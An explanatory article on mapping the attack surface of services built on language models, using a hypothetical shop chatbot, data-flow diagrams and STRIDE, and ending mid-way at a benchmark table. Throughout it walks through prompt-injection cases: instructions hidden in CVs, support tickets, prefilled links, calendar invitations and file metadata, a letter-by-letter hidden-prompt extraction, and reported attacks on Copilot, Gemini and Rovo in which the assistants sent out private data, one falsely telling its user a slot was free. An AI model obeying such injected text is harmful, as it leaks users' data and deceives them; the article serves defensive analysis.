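# Attack-surface analysis for services built on language models: untrusted inputs, file uploads and unfiltered outputs

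## What an attack surface is, and how a service built on a language model works

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an attacker can send data into the system or take data out of it. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally for the Windows operating system by listing features that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) then gave a definition that fits any software. The glossary entry *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is slightly wider. It also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect on the system, which for software nearly always means sending it data.

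An entry point is a place where data comes into the system from outside, and an exit point is a place where data leaves it. A login form and the page that follows it are obvious examples. Manadhata and colleagues also include less obvious ones. A program that reads a stored file or database record takes in whatever the last writer put there, so an attacker who can write to the store can reach the program without connecting to it. A call to another system is both an exit point and an entry point, because the program sends data out with the call and takes data in with the answer.

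Untrusted input is any data that someone outside the operator's control can write or alter, whoever delivers it. A customer's complaint letter is still untrusted when an employee forwards it. A trust boundary is a line that data crosses between parts of the system with different privileges or degrees of trust. Checks on untrusted input belong at these boundaries. A gap is a point on the attack surface where a needed check is missing or does not work.

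Manadhata and Wing (2011) argue in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* that a large attack surface lets an attacker exploit existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage, but does not imply that there are many vulnerabilities. They build a numerical metric on this idea. Their definition of an attack surface excludes side channels, such as guessing a secret from the time a computation takes.

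### A search box and a database

In an online shop, for example, a visitor types a product name into a search box, and the browser sends the text to the shop's server. A program there builds a query in SQL, the language that most databases accept, by pasting the text between two quotation marks in a fixed command. The search box is an entry point and the results page is an exit point. One trust boundary runs between the browser and the server. Another runs between the server and the database, where the shop's account has rights that the visitor lacks.

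The mistake is pasting the typed text straight into the command. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the product name and the rest as part of the command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this weakness (SQL injection) in a public catalogue of software flaws, gives the example of a query that should return only the logged-in user's items. The attacker adds a condition that is true of every row, and the database returns the whole table. Harmless input can trigger the same fault, since the apostrophe in the surname O'Reilly is the same character and breaks the query.

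Analysts describe such a flaw in terms of a source and a sink. A source is where untrusted data enters a program, here the parameter that carries the search text. A sink is an operation that does harm if untrusted data controls it, here the function that runs the query. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) explains that a vulnerability requires a path from source to sink along which nothing makes the data safe. The presence of a sink isn't enough to show a vulnerability, because many sinks can be used safely.

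For SQL, the safe method is a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the search text separately, as a value. The database can compare that value with product names but cannot treat it as part of the command, whatever characters it contains. MITRE prefers this to screening the input for dangerous characters, which it describes as "riddled with loopholes".

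### One request through the shop assistant

Suppose the shop now adds an ordinary chat assistant built on a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece. The chat is public and has no login. Customers can type questions and upload PDFs, Word documents (DOCX) and images. The assistant can look up orders, and it searches the shop's help articles and old tickets, which are records of earlier exchanges between customers and customer service. It replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that allows links and images. Staff use the assistant too, mainly to summarise tickets.

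A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, gives an order number, attaches the invoice as a PDF and asks for a replacement.

The browser sends the message and the file to the application code, the conventional program that the shop's developers wrote. This code opens the PDF and extracts the text that will go into the model's prompt. (If the file were an image, the code would resize it and pass it on directly, since the model also accepts pictures.) To find relevant documents, the code then converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the help articles and tickets with the closest embeddings. Developers call this pattern retrieval-augmented generation. Here the search returns an article on damaged goods and two old tickets about kettles.

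The next part is the prompt template, a fixed text with blanks. It opens with the shop's instructions, which tell the model to be polite, promise no refunds and discuss only the order whose number the customer has given. The application code fills the blanks with the retrieved passages, the invoice text, the conversation so far and the new message. The result is a single long text, the prompt, and the shop's developers wrote perhaps the first page of it.

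In most services, the code sends the prompt over the network to the company that runs the model. Software there splits the text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The model then computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The model's first reply to the kettle question is a tool call, which is meant for the application code and not the customer. A tool call is structured text that contains the name of a function the developers have made available, here the order lookup, and the value to use, here the order number. The model runs nothing itself. The application code recognises the tool call, queries the order database, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model replies with a paragraph about the replacement. The code returns it to the browser, where a script converts the Markdown into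 HTML, the language of web pages, and displays it.

### Why a model call differs from a database call

Filling in a prompt template resembles pasting search text into an SQL command, but SQL has placeholders that keep the text separate from the command, and language models have no equivalent. ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics*, a newsletter article for software engineers, traces almost every weakness of these systems to this lack of separation. The operator's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model computes each new token from the entire sequence before it, so any part of the sequence can affect the output as an instruction would.

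Many model providers let developers submit the operator's instructions and the user's message in separate fields, but both end up in the same sequence of tokens, with extra tokens marking where each begins. The fields therefore don't give the protection of a placeholder in a parameterised query, which prevents a database from running the value as a command. Training can make a model give more weight to one part of the sequence than to another, but no program enforces this, so marking a passage as data only makes the model less likely to act on it.

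Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text, as when a visitor to the shop's chat writes that the earlier rules no longer apply and asks for another customer's order. It is indirect if the text arrives in material that the model reads for someone else. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can attack the model without access to the recruiter's system by hiding a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him.

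Whether an injection is direct or indirect affects who the victim can be. In direct injection, the attacker works in his own conversation and can obtain only what the service will give that conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker's text enters another person's session, where the prompt contains that person's data and tool calls run with that person's permissions. An attacker uploading a doctored PDF to his own chat is close to the direct case, but if an honest customer receives the same PDF from someone else and uploads it, the injection is indirect.

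In an indirect injection attack made public in June 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated that one email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files, to retrieve internal files and send them to an outside server, according to ByteByteGo. The user had asked for ordinary work and had not opened the email. The email's text also got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect such injections. Microsoft has closed that path and reported that no customers were affected.

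There is some disagreement about whether prompt injection is a new kind of flaw. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security in the age of language models, groups it with SQL injection and other classic injection flaws because in each case untrusted input changes what a system does. David C sees only a surface resemblance, because a database treats instructions differently from data and a model does not. He considers the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar cure. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and the flaw is now rare in websites because better defaults removed its underlying cause. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have such a cure.

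The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The survey's grouping is useful for finding the places where injection can happen, but it is little help in predicting how well a fix will work. The evidence so far favours David C.'s position on how well fixes work. ByteByteGo cites a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated twelve proposed defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) with attacks that adapted to the defence. This doesn't prove that a reliable marking is impossible, but a shop building an assistant today should not count on having one.

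David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit the damage, chiefly through conventional code that restricts what the system can do.

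### Why the reply is untrusted too

If every token of the reply depends on the whole prompt, anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the reply. In the terms of Manadhata and colleagues, the reply is an answer from another system, so it enters through an entry point. The same applies to a tool call, which is a reply in a particular format. This is easy to forget because replies come from a component that the operator chose and pays for, so they feel like internal data.

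A program that receives the reply is therefore in the same position as the database behind the search box. The browser script that turns Markdown into HTML and the function that looks up orders may both be sinks. Singh and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for treating the model as the place where an attack ends, when in a web application it often passes the attack on to older, well-understood weaknesses. They match "improper output handling", a category from the lists of common risks published by the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) community, to two MITRE catalogue entries that are not specific to AI. One is the failure to encode or escape output before another program interprets it.

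An attacker can influence a reply but cannot dictate its exact words, and an injection that works once may fail the next time. David C expects attackers to need several tries, which gives a watchful operator some chance of noticing failed tool calls in the logs. But a public chat with no login lets anyone try as often as the operator's limits allow, and one successful attempt can leak a customer's data.

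### What the shop assistant holds, and who can write to it

The parts of the shop assistant differ a great deal in who can put text into them.

| Part | What it contains | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The shop's instructions and the blanks | The shop's developers |
| Chat message and conversation so far | Questions, and the assistant's earlier replies | Anyone on the internet; the model |
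| Uploaded file | A PDF, a DOCX or an image | The person who uploads it, and whoever made or altered the file before that |
| Help articles | Returns policy, product advice | Shop staff |
| Old tickets | Customers' complaints and the staff's answers | Anyone who writes to customer service; shop staff |
| Order records | Names, addresses, goods, delivery notes | Customers at checkout; the shop's own systems |
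| Model's reply | Markdown for display, or a tool call | The model, under the influence of everything above |

The shop fully controls only the prompt template and the help articles. Strangers wrote much of the text in old tickets, although staff treat them as internal records. A ticket written last spring can be included in the prompt for a different customer today if its wording is close enough to that customer's question. Order records also contain a smaller amount of customer-written text, in the free-text delivery notes.

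The order lookup uses a database account that can read every order in the shop. The chat has no login, so the application code cannot identify who is asking, and only the instruction in the prompt template confines a conversation to one customer's order. MITRE advises giving a database account the minimum privileges its task requires. David C cites a similar rule for models, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An anonymous visitor has no right to read anybody's order, so the shop assistant breaks this rule with the first message of every chat.

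Customers see replies in the public chat window. Staff see them on an internal page, in a browser logged in to the shop's own systems. When a staff member asks for a summary of a ticket, the model reads text that a stranger wrote and produces the Markdown that this browser displays.

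## Listing every way into and out of the service

The kettle request passes through the parts of the shop assistant that its developers would name first. An attacker's text can also reach parts that don't handle customer requests, such as a page where developers read saved conversations. To find all the parts, an analyst lists the components, draws how data moves between them and marks the trust boundaries. She then records who can write the data in each flow, lists the sinks and checks every element against a standard set of threats.

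### The components

The inventory starts from documents the developers already have. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells teams on its security blog to collect at least the data flows from request to response, the assumptions and the design decisions before they look for threats. For a service that uses a model, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) adds every system upstream and downstream of the model, the data formats these systems expect, the initial prompt and the model's settings. Brauchler wrote this list for companies that hire penetration testers (people paid to attack a system with its owner's consent), but an analyst needs the same documents for an inventory.

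Documents describe the system as somebody planned it, so the analyst also looks at what is running: the programs on the servers, the scheduled jobs, the accounts, and the web addresses that answer requests. In the shop she finds several things that the story of the kettle left out:

- a nightly job that copies closed tickets into the search index
- a log of every prompt and reply, kept for debugging, and a log viewer, which is a web page for reading it
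- an admin page where developers edit the prompt template
- "Ask about this product" links, which open the chat with a question already typed

The nightly job copies text from a mailbox, which anyone can write to, into an index, and any prompt may include text from that index. The job is easy to overlook because it has no user and no page.

The inventory should also include whatever the model can reach. *LLMs in Applications*, a guide to planning security tests from the consultancy Include Security, argues that if a user can talk to a model and the model can reach some data or function, the analyst should assume that the user can reach it too. In its hypothetical example, a support chatbot can reset the secret token on a customer's account, and its prompt allows customers to reset only their own. A user called Eve asks it to reset Bob's token and is refused. She then writes that Bob has asked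 for the reset, and the chatbot performs it and shows her the new token. The account system therefore belongs on the list, even though no customer connects to it directly. By this reasoning, the shop has to list its whole order database, not only the order that a customer is asking about.

### The data-flow diagram and its boundaries

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the operator's control, processes are running programs, data stores hold data between uses, and data flows are the arrows that connect the other three. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen write that the analyst first draws the whole system as one process surrounded by its users and third parties, then breaks that process into components, and one such breakdown is often enough.

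Shostack + Associates' *PHANTOM B Whitepaper* holds that these diagrams need no new symbols for language models. That is true of the notation, because a model is a process, but the analyst has to read the diagram differently. With a conventional program, she can confirm from the code that the delivery note on an order never affects which order the program looks up. She can't rule out this kind of influence with a model, so she has to treat every arrow into the model as connected to every arrow out of it.

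Written out as text, with double lines for flows that cross a trust boundary, the shop assistant looks like this:

```
customer's browser  <==>  application code
application code    <-->  text extraction
application code    <==>  order database
application code    <==>  model (at the provider)
customer's email     ==>  ticket store
ticket store         ==>  nightly job  -->  search index
help articles        -->  search index
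search index         ==>  application code
admin page           ==>  prompt template  -->  application code
application code     -->  log  ==>  log viewer
application code    <==>  staff console
```

The staff console is the internal page where employees use the assistant. Text extraction has a single line because it runs as part of the application code, with the same rights. This is already a finding, because text extraction opens files supplied by strangers.

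Deciding where the boundaries go is harder than drawing them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) marks eight in a healthcare service where a model answers questions with access to patient records: user, healthcare platform, external resources, orchestrator (the program that coordinates the model with everything else), LLM interaction, external communication, model management and data logging. A diagram that only traced the path of a patient's question would omit the last two, because model files and logs lie outside that path.

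Nagaraja and Bahsi treat flows across a boundary as possible attack paths and assume that flows inside one are secure, because the parts there trust each other. This assumption saves a lot of work but would be a serious mistake in the shop. The shop owns the ticket store, the search index and the application code, so an analyst might put all three inside one boundary labelled "the shop's servers". She would then never examine the path by which a stranger's ticket reaches another customer's prompt, because that path would lie wholly inside the boundary. To avoid this, she can draw boundaries according to who wrote the data as well as who owns the machine. The double lines on both sides of the search index come from that rule.

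### Recording each flow

For every flow, the analyst records who can write the data, whether they must log in, what checks the data passes and where it goes next. She includes in the table only checks that conventional code or a person carries out, and confirms each by reading the code, trying it or asking the people responsible. The prompt template's instruction to discuss only the customer's own order doesn't count, because nothing enforces it.

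| Point | Who can write the data | Login needed to write | Checks | Where the data goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Anyone | No | Length limit | Prompt, log |
| Question inside a link to the chat | Whoever makes the link | No | None | Chat box, then prompt |
| Contents of an uploaded file | The uploader and every earlier author | No | File type and size | Text extraction; for images, the model |
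| File name and metadata | The same people | No | None | Prompt, log, staff console |
| Old tickets | Anyone who emails customer service; shop staff | No | Spam filter | Search index, other customers' prompts, staff summaries |
| Help articles and prompt template | Shop staff | Yes | A colleague's review | Prompts |
| Result of the order lookup | Customers at checkout; the shop's own systems | No | Length limit on delivery notes | Prompt |
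| Tool call | The model | Does not apply | Format of the order number | Order database |
| Reply to a customer | The model | Does not apply | None | Markdown converter in the customer's browser |
| Reply in the staff console | The model | Does not apply | None | Markdown converter in a logged-in staff browser |
| Error message | The application code, which copies in part of the failed request | Does not apply | None | Customer's browser |
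| Log | Everyone whose text reaches a prompt | No | None | Log viewer in a developer's browser |
| Request to the model provider | The application code, with text from most rows above | Does not apply | Encryption on the way | The provider's servers |

First attempts at this list tend to miss several of these rows. The "Ask about this product" links carry the question in the web address, and the chat page copies it into the text box. Anyone can make such a link with a different question and send it to someone else. If the page also submits the question automatically, the recipient's conversation opens with the attacker's text, so an entry point that looks like ordinary typing can be used for indirect injection. Brauchler mentions related routes, such as persuading a user to submit a prepared prompt, or having a web page send the request from the user's browser without the user noticing. A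 link like this would be worse if it opened the staff console instead of the public chat, because the console runs with an employee's rights.

Services include file names in the prompt so the model can identify what the customer attached, such as a file called "invoice". Metadata, such as a document's title and author or an image's description, may also enter the prompt because the extraction library returns it by default. An analyst who writes only "PDF upload" in the table will probably test only the text on the page. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends inspecting file metadata for language that resembles instructions.

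Zhang and colleagues list tool outputs as a vector for prompt injection, alongside user messages and retrieved documents. In their example, an email search returns a message whose body contains an instruction to delete a folder. Developers tend to regard tool results as their own data because they come from their own database, but the delivery note on an order in the shop could carry an instruction in the same way.

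Error messages are exit points, and even one that displays little text can be useful to an attacker. Brauchler describes a service that takes a joke from the user and answers only "funny" or "unfunny", with a server error if the model replies with anything else. An attacker can ask the model to choose between the two words according to whether the first letter of its hidden prompt falls in the first half of the alphabet. By repeatedly halving the remaining range, the attacker can find that letter, and then the next. The method is slow and the model sometimes answers wrongly, but a program can repeat each question until the answer is clear. The shop would have a simpler leak of the same kind if its error for an order number that doesn't exist differed from its error for someone else's order, because anyone could then find out which order numbers are real.

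### Sinks and threats

After recording the flows, the analyst goes down the last column and marks the sinks, the places where untrusted data could do harm. The shop's sinks are the order lookup, the library that opens uploaded files, the two Markdown converters, the browsers that fetch any image a reply links to, and the log viewer. The image fetch is also an exit point, because the browser sends the image's full address, which the model wrote, to the server in that address.

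She then applies STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Microsoft developed:

- **Spoofing:** passing oneself off as another person or program.
- **Tampering:** altering data without permission.
- **Repudiation:** being able to deny an action afterwards.
- **Information disclosure:** obtaining data that one has no right to see.
- **Denial of service:** making the system unavailable to its users.
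- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining rights that one should not have.

In the version that Scandariato and colleagues describe, the kind of element determines which categories the analyst considers.

| Element | Categories to consider | A threat in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | A visitor gives someone else's order number |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | A reply carries another customer's address |
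| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Hundreds of similar tickets crowd the help articles out of the search results |
| Process | All six | A visitor with no rights reads orders through the model |

For each combination, Microsoft's method supplies a tree of more specific threats, and the analyst keeps those that fit the system. Her choice depends on her assumptions, so Scandariato and colleagues have her write them down when she draws the diagram. If the shop's analyst assumed that only employees write tickets, she would discard tampering with the ticket store as something only an insider could do, even though a customer can add a ticket by sending an email.

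Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly under any one STRIDE letter. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, applies STRIDE to several kinds of service and gives most threats more than one letter. For example, it gives four to an attack that gets an application to run code the model wrote: tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The overlap does little harm as long as the analyst uses the categories as a memory aid and doesn't waste time arguing over the right letter. Shostack + Associates keep STRIDE for the whole system and add a second mnemonic for threats specific to the model and the software around it.

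### What the published methods find and miss

Old tickets are a good test of a method because strangers write them but the shop treats them as its own data. Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, an article for the security firm NVISO, describes a hypothetical team that launches a similar support bot. The team attacks the chat box thoroughly and scans the replies for secrets. An attacker who can write to the bot's document collection then adds a document with a hidden instruction, and the bot discloses confidential identifiers in answer to an ordinary question. The team had never listed the document collection, so nobody tested it. It is easy to imagine a team making this mistake if it thinks of input as only what the user types.

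Bahmad proposes checks at three points: input, processing and output. "Processing" covers everything besides the input that enters the model's context, so it would lead the shop's analyst to list old tickets and tool results. But all three points lie along the path of a model call, so the list would omit the log viewer and the admin page. His output checks look for secrets, excessive length and unsafe tool calls, but a reply could pass all of them and still do damage when the staff console converts it to HTML. His sample code also mistakenly checks retrieved passages after it calls the model, which is too late to keep a bad passage out of the prompt.

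Brauchler advises architects to treat the model itself as a potential attacker and to give it access to nothing they would withhold from one. The shop's order lookup breaks this rule, since nobody would give an anonymous attacker an account that can read every order. The rule also covers internal interfaces that customers cannot see, which he says should count as publicly accessible. Old tickets are part of what he calls a persistent world, meaning data that isn't confined to one user's session. His example of a model that summarises forum comments closely resembles a staff member's request for a ticket summary.

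He considers only attacks that models introduce and says that his list is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues similarly exclude weaknesses that have nothing to do with the model. Neither approach would lead an analyst to examine the library that opens PDFs. This limit is sensible for a paper about new threats, but someone listing an attack surface needs to include the old ones too. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* argues for keeping old and new threats in one threat model, because an attacker can combine them in a single campaign.

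Analysts can also divide the attack surface by channel. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, studied custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers equip with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. They identified five channels through which data enters and leaves: conversation, files, the network, commands that run as programs, and authentication to other services. They considered cases where the developer, the user or both are malicious. Using STRIDE, they found 26 attack vectors and showed that 19 of them work at least partly.

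Tao and colleagues found that files a developer had uploaded for a custom GPT sat in a directory that any user could read by asking the GPT to run a short program. An analyst who examined only the file channel would have seen nothing wrong, because the data left through another channel. The paper's five channel categories only partly fit the shop assistant. It has a conversation channel and a file channel, and its order lookup fits loosely under the network, but the text of old tickets belongs to none of the five. Tao and colleagues do describe a malicious user altering shared content to affect other users, so their list of attacks covers this problem even though their list of channels does not.

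Moia and colleagues choose a scenario before listing its threats. They cover one scenario for developing a model and three for running one: a chatbot on the user's own device, an application in the cloud and an agent that acts for its user. The cloud application is the closest to the shop assistant. Its threats include several that someone looking only at the chat window would not think of, such as an employee of the cloud company, a forged server between the application and the model, and missing logs that let an attack go unnoticed. But the list attributes manipulated retrieval data to insiders or stolen credentials, and injected text to the internet, so it does not cover a ticket from an ordinary customer. The review also excludes models that take images directly, and the shop's model is one of them.

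For a service like the shop's, a data-flow diagram with STRIDE is the best base because it is the only one of these approaches that covers parts the model never touches. Brauchler's rule then corrects its main weakness, the temptation to trust whatever is inside the company. The attack lists of Bahmad, Zhang and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues can then be used to check for missing rows. This ranking is based on trying the methods on one constructed example, and nobody appears to have compared them by experiment.

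### How much a list leaves out

There is some discouraging evidence of how much STRIDE misses in conventional software. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years as they analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years, teams of about four worked from about 50 pages of documentation. The researchers counted the valid threats found per hour, the incorrect ones and those overlooked. They concluded that the method is fairly easy to learn but slow, and that many threats go undetected.

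How analysts apply the method may matter too. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), with 45 students, compared two ways of going through the diagram, element by element and interaction by interaction. In the second, the analyst considers a flow together with the parts at its two ends. An earlier experiment comparing the variants found that they differed significantly in recall, the share of real threats that analysts find, but not in precision or speed.

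Results from students analyzing a newspaper system may not apply to experienced analysts working on a chat assistant. No study seems to have measured how many entry points or threats such methods miss in a service built on a language model. The figure from Tao and colleagues, 19 of 26 vectors, is the share of attacks they thought of that would work, and doesn't measure how many they missed. A shop that has filled in its table should therefore expect gaps and look for them.

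The analyst starts with the code, tracing every blank in the prompt template back to a row in the table. A blank without a row is an entry point that she missed, and in the shop this is how she would find the file name. Next, she finds each place where the code receives a reply from the model and traces where that reply ends up. Last, she checks the web addresses that the servers answer, including those that no page links to any more. Automated tools can do part of this tracing.

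Network logs can show connections that the code review missed or that someone set up outside the code. Over a week or two, the operator records every connection that the servers make and compares the list with the diagram. The shop might discover that when the application crashes, it sends a report to an outside error-tracking company, with the customer's whole prompt attached. That exit point matters, and nobody would have included it in a description of the assistant. However, server logs cover only the recording period, so a job that runs once a quarter may not show up. They also omit connections that a user's browser makes by itself, such as fetching an image from a link in a reply, so the operator has to record the browser's traffic separately.

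A second analyst's list is useful in another way, because it gives a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. She must compile it without seeing the first. Suppose the first analyst finds n₁ points, the second finds n₂, and m points appear on both lists. The second analyst found m of the first one's n₁ points, so her rate of success is about m/n₁. If she did equally well on the surface as a whole, the total N satisfies n₂ ≈ N × m/n₁, which gives

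N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 13 points on one list, 10 on the other and 8 in common, the estimated total is a little over 16. The lists together contain 15 different points, so about one is probably missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that the two analysts work independently and that all points are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true, since everyone finds the chat box, and two analysts trained on the same checklist may both forget the log viewer. Shared habits like this increase the overlap and make the total too low, so the result is better read as a minimum. Choosing a second analyst with a different background helps, for example someone who runs the servers if the first one writes the code.

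### Changes that call for a new list

A list of entry and exit points can go out of date as the service changes. Moia and colleagues name seven design choices that alter the threats to a system: where its training or retrieval data comes from, where it runs, which software libraries it uses, whether users share the same model, how prompts reach the model, which tools and databases the model can use, and whether the model learns from use. A change in any of these is a reason to go through the table again.

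Some of these changes look too small to need a security review. If the shop adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and later trains the model on the votes, anyone on the internet can write to the training data. If it saves money by storing replies and reusing them for similar questions, it creates a data store that several customers share. Zhang and colleagues list badly chosen cache keys (the labels a program uses to find a stored reply) among the ways one user's data can reach another. A new blank in the prompt template always adds a row. An update to the text-extraction library may add one too, if the new version returns comments and tracked changes in Word documents that the old version ignored.

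Replacing the model with a newer version doesn't change where data enters and leaves the service, but an injection that used to fail may now succeed, or the reverse. The shop then has to repeat its tests but can keep its list of entry and exit points, unless the new version adds an ability such as searching the web.

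## Text that reaches the model from users and third parties

The table of entry points lists who can write each text, but the harm a text can do also depends on whose privileges the model has when reading it. A request for a list of recent orders should fail in an anonymous visitor's chat but may succeed in a session where an employee has logged in.

### Whose text and whose privileges

In the simplest case, a user attacks the service using only their own permissions. If the developers have set those permissions well, the user gains little beyond the wording of the prompt template, an embarrassing reply to post online, or free use of the model.

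A third party can act with a user's permissions by getting text into that user's session, for example through a link or a calendar invitation. The attacker needs no account, and the attack appears in the service's logs as an ordinary request from a legitimate user.

One customer can also attack others through data that the service shares between them, such as the shop's old tickets. A single malicious ticket can affect many people for months, including employees who ask for a summary of it.

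Attacks on other people are usually worse because the attacker gains new rights. In the shop the difference is smaller than it should be, since the order lookup already lets an anonymous visitor read every order. Narrowing the lookup's rights would stop that visitor but not the malicious ticket, because employees need access to orders for their work.

Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm Cato Networks that closely resembles the shop's ticket summaries. An outsider submits a support ticket containing an injection to a company that uses Atlassian's ticket software. When an employee later has a model process the ticket, the model follows the injection with the employee's privileges and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Willison blames the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. He would first block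 the sending of data by requiring a person to confirm any reply that an outsider could see.

The application code can't always distinguish a user's text from a third party's. Gispan, a researcher at the browser-security firm LayerX, reports that a browser extension with no special permissions could write into ChatGPT's prompt box, read the answer and remove the traces. The service receives this text as if the user had typed it. The same method worked on the Gemini panel in Google Workspace. A malicious extension can already read the open page, but the panel can also fetch mail and documents that the user hasn't opened.

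### Reprompt, the Gemini invitation and Rovo

Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, accepted a question in the web address and ran it when the page loaded. The shop's "Ask about this product" links work similarly. *Reprompt* (2026), from the security firm Varonis, describes an attack that placed an injection in a link to Microsoft's own site and started when a logged-in user clicked the link once.

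Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web requests, but it covered only the first request. The injected text made Copilot repeat the request, and the second one carried the data. The attacker's server then replied with instructions to send more data, and the exchange continued after the user closed the chat. In the demonstration, Copilot sent the user's name and location and a summary of the last conversation. Because the later instructions came from the server, nobody could tell from the link what data the attacker would take.

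Varonis reported the Reprompt flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to BeyondMachines. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, was not vulnerable. Varonis describes its own demonstrations but no attacks on real victims. In August 2026 it published CoSnitch, another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, which the United Nations University cites in its advice to users. The Reprompt patch evidently did not solve the wider problem of attacks that use links to an assistant.

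In the Gemini case, the attacker only needed to send a calendar invitation. Researchers at Miggo Security put an injection in the event's description, which took effect only when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings. Gemini read the description along with the rest of the calendar, created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it. It then told the user that the time slot was free. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendars.

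Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the finding and introduced a mitigation. The Hacker News does not mention any use of the flaw against real users.

Rovo is an assistant that searches Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks and tickets, and Confluence, which stores a company's documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security firm PromptArmor, documents an attack in which a user uploaded a file containing a hidden prompt injection and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo searched the tickets and documents as the user had asked, but then added their contents to a web address that the attacker controlled and opened it, which recorded the contents in the attacker's server logs. PromptArmor adds that an outsider's support ticket could carry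 the same injection. Switching off web search for the whole company didn't prevent the attack, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web addresses.

PromptArmor reported this to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published its findings on 5 August, saying that Rovo was still vulnerable. Varonis had meanwhile found another attack on Rovo, which it called RovoBlast, that used a prefilled link. Atlassian fixed that one on 8 July. As of 8 August, The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm that Atlassian had fixed the attack through uploaded content. It also notes that only PromptArmor's tests support the finding about the web-search setting, and it disputes the firm's term "zero-click" because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request.

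Neither firm reports an attack on a real organisation through Rovo, but this is weak evidence that none happened. A user who returned to the chat saw only the suggested ticket changes, so a victim would have had nothing to report.

### Limits, cleaning and marking

The simplest checks an operator can apply before the model reads a text are a length limit on each message and a rate limit on how many messages a visitor can send in a given time. Neither detects an injection, which may be a single sentence, but both reduce the number of attempts. The shop has no logins, so it would have to count messages by session or network address, although one attacker can use many addresses and a whole office may share one. Its length limit applies only to chat messages, so a ticket can be as long as an email.

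The next check is Unicode normalisation. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows several versions of what looks like the same text. A common procedure called NFKC replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones, so that later checks need to handle only one version. It doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" it resembles, or remove invisible zero-width characters. Developers need separate steps for these, but the steps can damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling and many emoji use zero-width characters. The code should also measure the text's length again after normalisation, since NFKC turns one Arabic ligature into 18 characters.

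The code then removes hidden text. Customers' emails often arrive as HTML, which can contain text that the reader never sees because it is styled to be invisible or placed off-screen. The shop should remove this text in the nightly job, before it enters the search index. Developers who add this check also have to rebuild the index, because it already contains the old tickets.

Last, when the code assembles the prompt, it puts markers around each retrieved passage. The prompt template includes an instruction to treat the text between the markers as data. Microsoft calls its technique for setting untrusted input apart "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in their own text, so the code should generate a new random marker for each request. Even then, the model may follow instructions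 in the passage, for the reasons given earlier.

### A benchmark with hidden instructions in social-web pages

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how well some of these checks work in retrieval-augmented generation. Guo and Wei built 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, in paired versions with and without an injected instruction. They hid the instructions in invisible text, off-screen text, image alt text, ARIA labels (descriptions for screen readers) and zero-width characters. For each question, the system retrieved five pages by default and passed them to one of four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The success rate is the share of questions for which the model followed an injected instruction.

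| Hiding place | No defence | Hidden markup removed | Unicode normalised | All defences |
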